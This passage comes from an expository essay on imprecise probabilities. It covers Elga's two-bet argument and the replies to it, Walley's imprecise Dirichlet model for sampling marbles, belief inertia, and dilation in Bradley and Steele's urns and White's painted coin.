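The results were different in a third experiment, which sold information separately from the bet. Forty-three students faced an urn of four marbles in unknown proportions. They could bet on it blind for a prize of €20, or see one marble first and bet for a smaller prize. Seeing a marble raised the chance of winning from 50 to about 62 per cent, so a prize of €16.20 with the sample was worth as much as €20 without it. On average the students would accept as little as €14.08, so they overpaid for the sample. Fifteen would take less than €14, and eight of these then planned bets that ignored or contradicted the marble they had paid to see. The pricing procedure was complicated, and Trautmann and Zeckhauser warn that some students may not have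 understood it, but the result does not suggest a general dislike of information.

Most students chose the unknown bag when the benefit of learning from the first bet was obvious, but not when it was less obvious. Thirty-two students chose between a bag with one red and one black marble and a bag with two marbles of the same colour, without knowing which colour. They would bet twice, and the first marble drawn from the second bag would make the next bet a certainty. Twenty-four chose that bag. When the same students then faced the four-chip problem, only 10 of the 32 chose the unknown bag, and 15 of the 24 who had just benefited from learning switched to the known one.

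These experiments are a better guide to how people treat unfamiliar odds than to how an agent with indeterminate probabilities should behave. The students knew how the bags had been filled, so they could in principle have worked out a precise probability for every mixture. But the experiments do show that feeling unsure of the odds does not reliably lead people to gather data, especially when they can only gather it by taking the option they are uneasy about. Trautmann and Zeckhauser give the example of a commuter whose usual route takes 30 minutes on average, and who has tried another route three times, in 28, 31 and 34 minutes. With years of commuting ahead, the new route is worth trying a few more times, but few of the people they asked saw this.

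### Elga's two bets

An agent who declines unknown bets can also lose out with no learning involved. In the paper that introduced the toothpaste and the jellyfish, Elga uses this to argue that perfectly rational agents always have sharp credences. Let H be a proposition such as "it will rain tomorrow". Someone offers the agent two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
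- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so declining both forgoes $5. A precise Bayesian will not decline both without a change of mind, because bet A is worth taking at any credence in H below 60 per cent and bet B at any credence above 40 per cent, so at least one is always worth taking.

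If the agent's probability for H instead runs from 10 to 80 per cent, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility permits the agent to decline A, because declining is best at 80 per cent, and then to decline B, because declining is best at 10 per cent. Levi accepts this, since he does not require an agent to use the same probability function in separate decisions. Elga thinks declining both bets is absurd, and admits that his only argument is to ask the reader to picture someone doing it.

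Elga also considers ways to avoid the result. The agent could bet as if the probability were 45 per cent, the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45, but if the evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 45 per cent, it is hard to see how it could support that price. Or the range could narrow whenever the agent acts, so that declining bet A leaves only probabilities of 60 per cent or more. But then someone who put on a rain poncho on a whim would have to become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather.

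A more natural idea is to choose a plan for both bets at the start. Taking both beats declining both by $5 under every probability in the range, so all three decision rules exclude the plan of declining both. The difficulty is keeping to the plan. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has declined bet A and now considers bet B, and in another she is offered only bet B. Her beliefs and her possible future gains and losses are the same in both. Elga concludes that if she may rationally decline bet B in one situation, she may also do so in the other. Some philosophers answer that a rational agent has reason to carry out a plan because it is her plan. Elga finds a bare rational requirement not to break plans about as plausible as one not to break mirrors.

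### Replies to Elga

An agent who follows maximin needs only some foresight to take both bets, not a commitment to a plan. An agent who has taken bet A will also take bet B, because that secures $5, while declining it leaves a worst case of −$5. An agent who has declined bet A will also decline bet B, because taking it has a worst case of −$7.50. Looking ahead, the agent sees that the first choice is between $5 and nothing, and so takes both bets. Several philosophers made this kind of reply, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes the argument, but adds that the rule still sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid information.

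Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with imprecise probabilities cannot look ahead in this way. The example is a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London on some distant New Year's Day. Most people would buy it for 1 cent and refuse it at 99 cents, but at 45 cents they might go either way on a whim. If that is typical, an agent deciding whether to take bet A cannot tell what they will do about bet B. This is a good objection to maximin as a description of people. It is weaker against an ideal agent who strictly follows maximin and knows it, and Elga's original claim was about ideal agents. But a rule that settles every choice gives up part of the appeal of ranges, which was that thin evidence could leave a choice open.

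The philosopher Sarah Moss leaves the choice open and uses psychology to explain how people make it. On her view, as Lennertz (2022) describes it in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, an agent with a range of credences must "identify with" one precise credence in it at a time and act on that. People cannot usually switch within moments, so someone offered Elga's bets in quick succession will normally take at least one. Over a longer period, switching can be reasonable. In Moss's example, a woman's elderly mother must move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city. The woman decides that her mother would be happier with her, so she refuses to swap five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. By the next morning she thinks the opposite, with no new evidence, and refuses to swap 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. She would have gained one ticket by accepting both offers, but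 she hardly seems irrational.

This explains why declining both of Elga's bets looks so odd, but it does not forbid doing so. An agent who could change their mind between the two offers would do nothing wrong by declining both. Bradley points out that Moss's view also cannot justify Ellsberg's choices, since no single member of the set favours both I over II and IV over III. Rules proposed by Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud cannot justify them either. Each avoids Elga's problem by ruling out sequences of choices that no single member of the set would support, and the Ellsberg pattern is such a sequence.

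Bradley holds that maximin with foresight passes both tests, but this is true only if the agent considers each of Ellsberg's choices separately. Bradley's version uses two draws from the same urn, with the first ball put back, and offers I or II on the first draw and III or IV on the second. If b is the probability of blue, choosing II and then III is worth b + (1 − b) = 1, whatever b is. Choosing I and then IV is worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. An agent who adds the bets together, as the answer to Elga requires, is therefore indifferent between known and unknown chances across the two draws, and no longer prefers the Ellsberg pattern.

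Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend rules that permit declining both bets. They argue that a decision rule may allow a sure loss as long as it doesn't require one, and E-admissibility never requires anyone to turn down Elga's $5. They add that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever too different to rank, which seems too strong a conclusion from a pair of bets. This is probably the best reply for someone who thinks that ignorance should leave choices open. However, the rule gives no grounds for criticizing an agent who does turn down the $5.

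Elga's agent learns nothing between the bets, but the same stakes can test whether having a range of probabilities is a reason to gather evidence. Suppose the agent can buy a perfectly reliable weather forecast for $2 before the first bet. An agent who buys it takes only the winning bet and ends up with $13 whether or not it rains. Without the forecast, no way of answering the two offers has an expected value above $12.50 under any probability in the range. Buying the forecast is therefore best under every probability in the range, so all three rules require it, including those that would have let the agent decline both bets. Anyone with a single credence between 10 and 80 per cent should buy it too.

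## A bag of marbles: how sampling narrows a range of probabilities

The perfect weather forecast settles Elga's question at once, but most evidence comes in small pieces, and after each piece the agent has to decide whether to look for another. An agent with a range of probabilities therefore needs to know how fast the range should narrow. The statistician Walley (1996) worked out an answer for a closed bag of coloured marbles. The agent knows nothing about the contents, not even which colours are possible. Someone repeatedly shakes the bag, draws a marble, notes its colour and puts it back. The agent has to judge how probable it is that the next marble will be red.

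### Why the grouping of colours matters

A precise Bayesian who knows nothing about the marbles might give every colour the same probability, but that probability depends on how they list the colours. If the list is "red, not red", the probability of red is 1/2. If the list is the eleven basic colour terms of English, the probability is 1/11, as Vallinder points out in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*.

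Drawing marbles reduces this disagreement but does not remove it. In Walley's example, six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. A worked example on CRAN, an archive of software for the statistical language R, reproduces his answers for an agent who starts with a uniform prior over the possible mixtures of the listed colours.

| List of colours | Probability of red before drawing | After one red in six draws |
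|---|---|---|
| Red and three other colours | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Red, not red | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Two shades of red, not red | 0.667 | 0.333 |

With a uniform prior, the agent in effect adds one imaginary marble of each listed colour to the real draws. If one of six draws was red and four colours are listed, the probability that the next marble is red is (1 + 1)/(6 + 4) = 0.2. Splitting red into two shades adds an imaginary red marble and raises this probability, while splitting the other colours adds imaginary marbles that are not red and lowers it.

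Walley requires that the answer not depend on the list. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, explains that no single prior can meet this requirement and also treat the listed colours alike. A range can, but before any draws it has to be vacuous (from 0 to 1). If the agent treats K colours alike, the lower probability of each is at most 1/K, because lower probabilities for exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. The list can be any length, so the lower probability of red must be 0. By the same argument, the lower probability of "not red" is 0, so the upper probability of red is 1.

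A precise Bayesian can object that few people know as little about a bag of marbles as Walley supposes. Someone with some idea of which colours are common has a reason to prefer some lists to others. A weaker objection is that being offered a bet on red is a good reason to use the list "red, not red". Someone offered separate bets on red, blue and green would then have an equally good reason to give each colour a probability of 1/2, and these probabilities add up to 1.5.

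### Deriving the range

Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, uses a set of Dirichlet priors, which extend the Beta priors for coins to more than two outcomes. For the probability of red, only two features of such a prior matter. One is t, the probability of red before any draws. The other is s, which measures how strongly the agent holds to that starting point. The prior is equivalent to s imaginary draws, of which a fraction t were red. After n reds in N real draws, the probability that the next marble is red is

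(n + st)/(N + s).

This is an average of the observed frequency, n/N, and the starting probability, t, with weights N and s. The uniform prior for the unseen coin has t = 0.5 and s = 2. The Beta(500,500) prior has s = 1,000, so one toss hardly changed the agent's credence.

Walley fixes s and includes every value of t between 0 and 1. The formula approaches the lower probability of red, n/(N + s), as t approaches 0, and the upper probability, (n + s)/(N + s), as t approaches 1. The width of the range is therefore s/(N + s), which starts at 1 and falls to a half after s draws. The number of colours does not appear in these formulas, so it makes no difference how the agent lists the colours.

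After one red in six draws, the range with s = 2 runs from 1/8 to 3/8, or 0.125 to 0.375. With s = 1 it runs from 1/7 to 2/7, or 0.143 to 0.286. All three uniform-prior answers fall inside the first range, but one of them, 0.333, is outside the second.

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, connects the range with s = 1 to a single prior that Wilfred Perks proposed in 1947, which spreads one imaginary draw evenly over the listed colours. Under Perks's prior, dividing red into more and more shades raises the probability of red towards (n + 1)/(N + 1), and dividing the other colours lowers it towards n/(N + 1). So a precise Bayesian who tried every possible list would arrive at Walley's range.

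Very small and very large values of s both give unreasonable results. If s is close to 0, an agent who has drawn one red marble is almost certain that the whole bag is red. If s is huge, thousands of draws barely narrow the range. Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. When there are only two categories, the range with s = 1 matches the confidence limits that non-Bayesian statisticians use for predicting the next draw, and the range with s = 2 includes the answers from both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior. With many colours, s would have to be as large as the number of colours to include the uniform prior's answer, so the range would again depend on how many colours are listed. Bernard concedes that there is no accepted principle for setting an upper limit on s.

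Bradley treats the choice of s as depending on how much risk of error an agent will accept in drawing conclusions. That is reasonable, but it gives agents who use ranges much the same freedom that Joyce objected to in precise Bayesians. Suppose two agents both start by claiming to know nothing about the bag, and both want to narrow their range to a width of 0.05. The agent with s = 2 needs 38 draws, while the agent with s = 1 needs 19.

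### When to stop drawing

The model gives a simple rule for when to stop sampling. Suppose the agent may stake 1 at even money that the next marble will be red, stake 1 at even money that it won't be, or decline to bet. With s = 2, the agent keeps drawing until one of the bets has a positive expected value at every probability in the range, including the end points.

| Reds in draws | Range for red | Width | Decision |
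|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 1 | unsettled |
| 3 in 3 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | bet on red |
| 6 in 10 | 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.167 | unsettled |
| 60 in 100 | 0.588 to 0.608 | 0.020 | bet on red |
| 500 in 1,000 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.002 | unsettled |

Six reds in ten draws don't quite settle the bet, because a bet on red only breaks even at the lowest probability in the range. Sixty reds in a hundred draws settle it easily, although the observed frequency is the same. The lowest probability of red, n/(N + s), is above 1/2 when the reds outnumber the other marbles by more than s. With s = 2, the agent therefore stops drawing when either the reds or the other marbles are ahead by three.

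The agent can bet on the wrong side even when all the probabilities in the set favour the same bet. Suppose 45 per cent of the marbles are red. An agent who stops as soon as one side is three ahead will bet on red about 35 per cent of the time. A larger s would reduce this risk but require more draws.

The width of the range is a poor guide to when to stop drawing. Three reds in a row settle the bet while the width is still 0.4, but 500 reds in 1,000 draws leave it unsettled with a width of 0.002. More draws are hardly worthwhile by then, because at any probability in the range neither side of the bet has an expected gain above 0.002. The width also depends only on s and the number of draws, so after 38 draws it is 0.05 however many of the marbles were red. As a measure of how much the agent has seen, it therefore adds nothing to the number of draws, which a precise Bayesian can also count.

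The set is more useful for showing whether the case for another draw depends on the prior. After six reds in ten draws, a uniform prior over the proportion of reds gives red a probability of 7/12. Even if the next marble is not red, this falls only to 7/13 and red is still the better bet, so one more draw is worth nothing. But with t close to 0, the probability of red is about 1/2 and the next marble decides which side to back, so the draw is worth almost 1/13, or about 0.077. At a price of 0.05, the draw is therefore worth buying under the second prior but not the first, just as the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave different answers about a toss of the unseen coin. A precise Bayesian can calculate either value, but would have to try other priors to find out how much the answer depends on the choice of prior.

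The limit on s also changes what a cautious agent should do. With a set of all Beta priors, free tosses of the unseen coin were worth nothing under maximin. With s = 2, a maximin agent still gains nothing from a single free draw, because after one red the range runs from 1/3 to 1 and the agent declines both bets. With three free draws, however, the agent will bet on a color if all three marbles are that color, and this plan has an expected gain of at least 0.3 under every prior in the set. So even an agent who begins with a range from 0 to 1 can have a reason to sample if they can take several draws before choosing.

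### Other questions about the same bag

The width of the range for the next draw depends only on the number of draws, but this is not true of every question about the bag. Bernard gives an example with 100 draws, none of them red. With s = 1, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 0 and about 0.01, but the probability that more than one marble in 1,000 is red ranges from 0 to 0.905. A bag with no reds and a bag with two in 1,000 would both very often produce 100 draws without a red, so the draws do little to distinguish them and the answer depends largely on the prior.

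If the agent distinguishes only red from not red, a uniform prior gives about 0.90 for this second question and the Jeffreys prior about 0.65. An agent who reported only one of these figures would not show that the other was available. The difference could matter to someone buying a large batch of components. After 100 inspections without a defect, the buyer can be confident that the next component will be sound, but not that the defect rate is below one in 1,000. If the contract depends on that rate, the buyer has a reason to keep inspecting.

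In other models, the width depends on more than the sample size even for the next draw. Mangili and Benavoli (2013) propose one in *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex*, where the range runs from (n − ½)/N to (n + m/2)/N and m is the number of other colours drawn so far. After the six draws in Walley's example, the range is 0.083 to 0.333. A more varied sample gives a wider range, which seems sensible, since variety is a sign that the bag is complicated. However, if the agent counts blue and green together as "not red", the upper end falls to 0.25, so the answer again depends on the list of colours. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, instead use no Dirichlet priors and assume nothing about how many colours there could be.

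### When the range never narrows

Walley's range narrows because every prior in his set has the same modest s. The set of all Beta priors had no limit on s, so its range still ran from 0 to 1 after 300 tosses. Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia.

Joyce describes, but does not endorse, one natural remedy, which is to exclude priors that start close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proves that this is not enough. Suppose every prior in the set must start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. A prior that starts at 0.89 with an s of one million moves only to about 0.8896. For any value between 0.1 and 0.9, and any run of tosses, the set contains some prior with a large enough s to finish at exactly that value, so the range never narrows. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio between the two parameters of each Beta prior, but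 this restricts only t, the starting probability, so his own proof rules it out too.

Bradley concludes that s causes the inertia, and that putting a maximum on s prevents it even if t can still be anything between 0 and 1. But the agent is then no longer completely ignorant. Walley's model is an example of near-ignorance, in which the agent's probabilities are vacuous for some questions, such as the colour of the next marble, but not for all. With s = 2, the probability that exactly one of the next two marbles is red is at most 1/3 before anyone has drawn a marble. If half the marbles were red, it would be 1/2. The agent therefore starts out at least two-thirds sure, without any evidence, that the next two marbles will either both be red or both not be red. With s = 1, the agent is at least three-quarters sure.

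Bradley sees nothing wrong with this, because he thinks a completely ignorant agent should not be able to learn. The set of all possible priors includes some on which a long run of reds makes another red less probable. An agent who cannot exclude those priors is like a sceptic who doubts that the past is a guide to the future. On this view, it is a small concession to assume that the order of the draws doesn't matter and that s is modest.

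Vallinder argues that evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, cannot make even this concession. Before the agent has any evidence, almost nothing rules out any prior, so the range for every proposition that could be true or false runs from 0 to 1. It stays there unless the evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation. Learning about objective chances would not help. To infer from a coin's symmetry that it is fair, the agent would first need some confidence that symmetry matters and the time of day does not, and the range for that claim also runs from 0 to 1. This goes much further than Joyce's concession about total ignorance, since it would stop anyone from learning anything from samples.

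Most of the other repairs also require the agent to go beyond the evidence. The agent could discard priors that gave the observed results too low a probability, but Vallinder notes that the final set may then depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, and may even be empty. The agent could instead give some priors more weight than others, much as Lassiter proposed, but this again raises the question of where the weights come from.

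*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* defends Kyburg's system, which uses no priors, as a solution for evidentialists. The system bases a probability on what the agent knows about frequencies in groups to which the case belongs, and it has rules for choosing between groups. If 90 to 95 per cent of swans are white but only 1 to 5 per cent of Australian swans are, the probability that a particular Australian swan is white is 0.01 to 0.05. As the agent draws more marbles, the estimate of how many are red becomes more exact and the range narrows. However, an agent's probability after learning something need not equal the conditional probability they held beforehand, and the paper accepts that this makes the system unattractive as a guide to ideally rational choice. To work out a draw's value in advance, as Good's theorem does, the agent needs to know exactly how each result would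 bear on the later bet.

### When the observations can be wrong

The model also assumes that the agent never mistakes a marble's colour. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) drop this assumption in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*. Suppose s = 2 and the agent sees two marbles that both look red. If the agent cannot be wrong about the colour, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from 0.5 to 1. If there is any chance, however small, of mistaking red for another colour and another colour for red, the range is 0 to 1, as it was before the draws, and it stays there however many marbles the agent sees.

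The priors with t close to 0 or 1 cause this. An agent whose t is close enough to 0 is almost certain that the bag contains no red marbles, so it attributes each apparent red marble to a mistake. A single red marble would rule out such a bag if mistakes were impossible, but when they are possible, no run of results rules out any mixture. A long enough run would change the mind of an agent with any particular t, but the set always includes values of t even closer to 0, for which that run is too short.

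In another example from Piatti and colleagues, the agent misreads one marble in five and records 12 reds in 35 draws. The probability that the next marble is red stays at or below about 0.34 for nearly every prior in the set and rises to 1 only when t is above 0.99999, so the upper end of the range comes entirely from priors that hardly anyone would defend. Priors with t near 0 are easier to defend here, because a bag with no reds would produce about seven apparent reds in 35 draws at this error rate.

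Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, prove a general version of this result for all near-ignorance sets, including those that do not use Dirichlet priors. If the observed data could have occurred whatever the true proportions were, any probability that was vacuous before the data is still vacuous afterwards. Their main example is a medical test with known rates of false positives and false negatives. If both rates are above zero and an agent starts with a vacuous probability that the next person is ill, that probability stays vacuous however many people the agent tests. Almost every real measurement can go wrong, so this is a serious problem for using the model outside textbook examples.

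A precise Bayesian does not have this difficulty. With a uniform prior over the proportion of reds and perfect observation, drawing two red marbles raises the probability of red to 0.75. If the agent misreads one marble in 100, the probability rises to about 0.747. A precise Bayesian can therefore usually ignore very small error rates safely, but Piatti and colleagues warn that an agent with a near-ignorance set cannot.

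Excluding extreme starting points helps here, although it did not help with belief inertia. Suppose the agent keeps s = 2 and limits t to values between 0.01 and 0.99. With the same error rate of one in 100, two apparent reds give a range of about 0.48 to 0.995, compared with 0.505 to 0.995 under perfect observation. So the agent needs to limit both s and t to learn from fallible observations.

Limiting t means giving up the requirement that led Walley to the model. If "red" and "not red" must each start with a probability of at least 0.01, red can start as high as 0.99. If the agent instead lists red and three other colours, with the same minimum for each, red can start no higher than 0.97. A list of more than 100 colours could not meet the minimum. Piatti and colleagues still recommend looking for sets of priors that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance, even if the agent can then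 no longer treat all colours alike and ignore how they are grouped.

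## Two mixed urns: when free evidence makes probabilities less determinate

With fallible observations, an agent's range for the next marble could stay just as wide. Free and perfectly reliable evidence can even make a range wider, as Bradley and Steele show with a second version of their two urns. Each urn holds ten marbles, and a fair coin decides which urn the marble comes from. This time the agent knows only that there are ten black marbles and ten white ones in total, not how they are split between urn X and urn Y.

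### From exactly 0.5 to anything from 0 to 1

Suppose that one member of the agent's credal set gives a probability of x that a marble from X is black. Any black marble missing from X must be in Y, so the same member gives a probability of 1 − x that a marble from Y is black. Before the agent learns which urn the coin picked, this member's probability of black is

½x + ½(1 − x) = ½.

The x cancels out, so every member's probability of black is exactly 0.5. If the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the member's probability of black becomes x for urn X or 1 − x for urn Y. Nothing the agent knows rules out any split, so x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability of black then ranges from 0 to 1 whichever urn was picked.

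| Member's opinion of urn X | Black, before learning the urn | Black, if the urn is X | Black, if the urn is Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten black | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight black, two white | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Five black, five white | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten white | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Statisticians call this dilation. The range widens whichever result the observation brings, so the agent knows in advance that it will widen. Each member updates in the ordinary way, and most end up with a more definite opinion about the marble than before, but the range widens because their opinions move in different directions.

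### Paying not to learn

The agent may again bet on black, gaining 3 if the ball is black and losing 1 if it is not. Before the agent learns which urn it is, the bet has an expected value of 1 under every member of the set, as it did with the first pair of urns. Afterwards the expected value is 4x − 1 if the urn is X and 3 − 4x if it is Y, so in both cases it ranges from −1 to 3. A maximin agent will then decline the bet, because its lowest expected value is −1 and declining is worth 0.

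An agent who reasons backwards foresees that learning the urn leads to no bet and a value of 0, while not learning it leads to a bet worth 1. The maximin agent will therefore pay any fee below 1 to avoid learning the urn.

This is surprising because Good's theorem applies to each member separately. Bradley and Steele imagine a committee that includes Mrs Black, who is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White, who is sure that they are all in Y. If Mrs Black alone could decide, she would want to learn which urn the coin had picked, since she expects to gain 1.5 by betting if it is X and declining if it is Y. Mr White would do the opposite and expects the same gain. But neither controls the later decision. Whichever urn the coin has picked, one of them expects the bet to lose, so the committee declines under maximin. Both would therefore rather the committee did not find out which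 urn it was. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he would do if he were free when he heard the sirens.

The usual defence of free evidence is that an agent can always ignore it. A comparison of complete plans shows that the maximin agent would like to ignore the evidence before seeing it, but will not want to ignore it afterwards.

| Plan | Expected value before learning | Lowest value |
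|---|---|---|
| Bet whichever urn it is | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only if it is X | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bet only if it is Y | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the first plan before the agent learns which urn it is, but leads to the last plan afterwards. The agent would not object if a computer learned which urn it was and carried out whichever plan the agent had chosen. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the real platitude behind "look before you leap" is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so for free. This includes the option of doing the same thing whatever the answer. Learning the answer first is one way to do this, but it fails if the agent will no longer want to carry out the best plan.

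### Earlier versions of the problem

Dilation can occur without complete ignorance. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler discuss an example from Seidenfeld in which an event G has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent wins 1 if the coin "matches" G (heads and G happens, or tails and it doesn't) and loses 1 otherwise. The agent can pay 0.50 to get out of this bet. Before the toss, the probability of a match is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 0 and the agent keeps it. After the agent sees the coin, the probability of a match ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the bet could be worth as little as −0.80. A maximin agent would then pay the 0.50, so it would rather not see the result of the toss.

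In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out conditions under which dilation occurs and described some sets of probabilities around the uniform distribution that are immune to it. They pointed out dilation's conflict with Good's theorem in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994). Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave a sequential decision much like the urn example in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), as Bradley and Steele acknowledge.

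Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004) draws the more practical conclusion that an agent in this position should sometimes ignore what they have learned. Grünwald and Halpern consider an agent who knows the probability of what matters and then observes something else, without knowing how the two are related. For example, a doctor might know how common a disease is and then learn the patient's address. Many doctors would disregard the address, even though it might be relevant. Grünwald and Halpern show that ignoring such an observation gives the best worst-case result, which is also why "bet whichever urn it is" ranks first in the table of plans.

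They also find that, with small samples and some prediction tasks, an agent who updates a single "noninformative" prior predicts worse than one who ignores the data. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which concerns only expected gains.

### A rule that permits avoidance but never requires it

Bradley and Steele draw a trilemma from the urns. Each of these claims looks plausible, but they cannot all be true:

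1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. A rational agent may have indeterminate probabilities.
3. Every plausible decision rule for such agents sometimes allows them to pay to avoid free evidence.

Maximin clearly supports the third claim, but it is strict and has other critics. Bradley and Steele therefore turn to maximality, which they call the non-dominated-set rule and consider the most permissive reasonable rule.

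The rule must be extended to cover the urns, because an agent who learns which urn it is may then either bet or decline, and cannot predict which. For Mrs Black, learning could be worth 1.5 (betting only on X), 1 (always betting), 0 (never betting) or −0.5 (betting only on Y). Paying δ not to learn is worth 1 − δ. Bradley and Steele exclude an option only if, for every member, the most it could be worth is less than the least the alternative could be worth. For Mrs Black, 1 − δ lies between the least and the most that learning could be worth, so the agent may either learn or pay.

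They prove that this rule always permits learning free evidence. Suppose the agent learns the evidence and then always chooses the option that is best according to some probability function in the set. By Good's theorem, that function assigns this plan at least as high an expected utility as not learning. The rule permits each of these choices, because an option that is best according to one function cannot be worse than an alternative according to all of them. Learning could therefore turn out at least as well as not learning according to that function, so the rule cannot exclude it. E-admissibility also always permits learning free evidence, for the same reason.

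Bradley and Steele resolve the trilemma by weakening the first claim. Their weaker version is that an agent should never be required to avoid free evidence. Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy this weaker claim, but maximin does not.

The weaker requirement allows many bad choices. Mrs Black's figures overlap for any fee below 1.5, so the rule lets the agent pay 1.2 to avoid learning which urn it is. The agent would then make a bet worth 1 and expect to lose 0.2 overall under every member of the set. They could instead have learned this for free, declined to bet and lost nothing. The rule permits the payment because the agent cannot rule out choosing badly after learning. Elga's two bets raised the same difficulty for permissive rules.

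Bradley and Steele doubt that any rule can do better. Maximin ranks all options, but it violates the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two options should survive when each is mixed with the same third option. They show that an agent whose preferences reverse in this way can end up paying to avoid information. Maximality does not rank all options. Pedersen and Wheeler, however, mention a rule that does require agents to accept free evidence. It first finds the E-admissible options and then chooses among them with the least informative probability function in the set. With the urns, that function would presumably treat each urn as half black, and the agent would bet whichever urn the coin picked. But this agent behaves like a precise Bayesian with that one prior, so the rule preserves the value of evidence by giving the other functions in the set little influence on the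 choice.

### White's painted coin

The philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue that indeterminate credences are irrational even if nobody places a bet. In his puzzle, Jack has a coin that an agent knows is fair. Jack knows whether some proposition p is true, but the agent has no idea. Jack paints over the coin, writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side, and writes the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin in front of the agent, and it lands with "p" facing up.

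The agent now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so the credences in heads and in p must be equal. The credence in heads was 0.5 and the credence in p ranged from 0 to 1, so at least one has to change. It seems wrong for the credence in p to become 0.5, since the toss of a fair coin is no evidence about p. The usual way of updating a credal set instead dilates the credence in heads to the range from 0 to 1.

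White objects that the same thing would have happened if "not p" had landed face up. The agent therefore knows before the toss that their credence in heads will run from 0 to 1. According to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, an agent who supposes that their later credence in something will have a certain value should already give it that value. The principle has known exceptions, such as an agent who expects to be drunk, but none applies here. So the agent's credence in heads should already run from 0 to 1 before the toss, which is absurd for a coin they know to be fair.

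The puzzle is compelling partly because it seems that seeing the painted side should not affect the credence in heads at all. Precise Bayesians cannot generally agree. If an agent's credence in p is 0.3, seeing "p" moves the credence in heads to 0.3, and seeing "not p" moves it to 0.7. The credence in heads stays the same only if the credence in p was 0.5.

Joyce replies that the agent ends up in a different state depending on which side lands face up. The members that assign p a high probability give heads a high probability if "p" lands face up and a low one if "not p" does, while the members that assign p a low probability do the reverse. The two states have the same range of probabilities for heads but are mirror images of each other. If so, the agent has no single future opinion to adopt in advance.

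Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), finds this reply inadequate. In Topey's example, Mark can't remember who came to his party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda came, 0.7 that Becky did and 0.7 that Carl did. Tomorrow a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Either way, his credence that Amanda came will be 0.5. His credences about Becky and Carl will differ depending on which he is told, but he should plainly raise his credence about Amanda to 0.5 now. Topey concludes that differences of this kind do not prevent Reflection from applying.

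The painted coin is less like Mark's case than it looks. If Mark has a single probability function, his credence that Amanda is present must equal the average of the credences he expects to have later. Both of those are 0.5, so his figure of 0.3 breaks the rules of probability once he knows what his friend will do. With the painted coin, a member that gives p a probability of 0.3 will later give heads either 0.3 or 0.7, which averages to 0.5. Every member satisfies Reflection on its own, and the conflict appears only if one treats the range from 0 to 1 as the agent's whole opinion about heads, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against.

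### An unknown connection

A more positive defence of dilation is that it correctly represents how little the agent knows about what the evidence means. Learning the urn says a great deal about the marble's colour if all the black marbles are together, and nothing if each urn has five. The agent also has no idea which way the evidence points. Pedersen and Wheeler measure the connection between evidence H and a proposition E, under a single probability function, by

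p(E and H) / (p(E) × p(H)).

This ratio is 1 if H and E are independent, above 1 if H makes E more probable, and below 1 if it makes E less probable. For "the marble is black" and "the urn is X", it is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for Mrs Black, 0 for Mr White, and 1 for a member who thinks that each urn is half black. Pedersen and Wheeler prove that dilation occurs exactly when a similar pattern holds for every possible result, with the functions near the top of the new range having a ratio above 1 and those near the bottom having a ratio below 1.

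Dilation is a mistake when the agent knows that the evidence has no bearing on the proposition, because a set that includes probability functions on which the evidence is relevant then misrepresents what the agent knows. Pedersen and Wheeler call this "improper" dilation, and it can be fixed by correcting the set. In the urn and painted coin examples, dilation is not a mistake, because the agent doesn't know how the evidence bears on the proposition.

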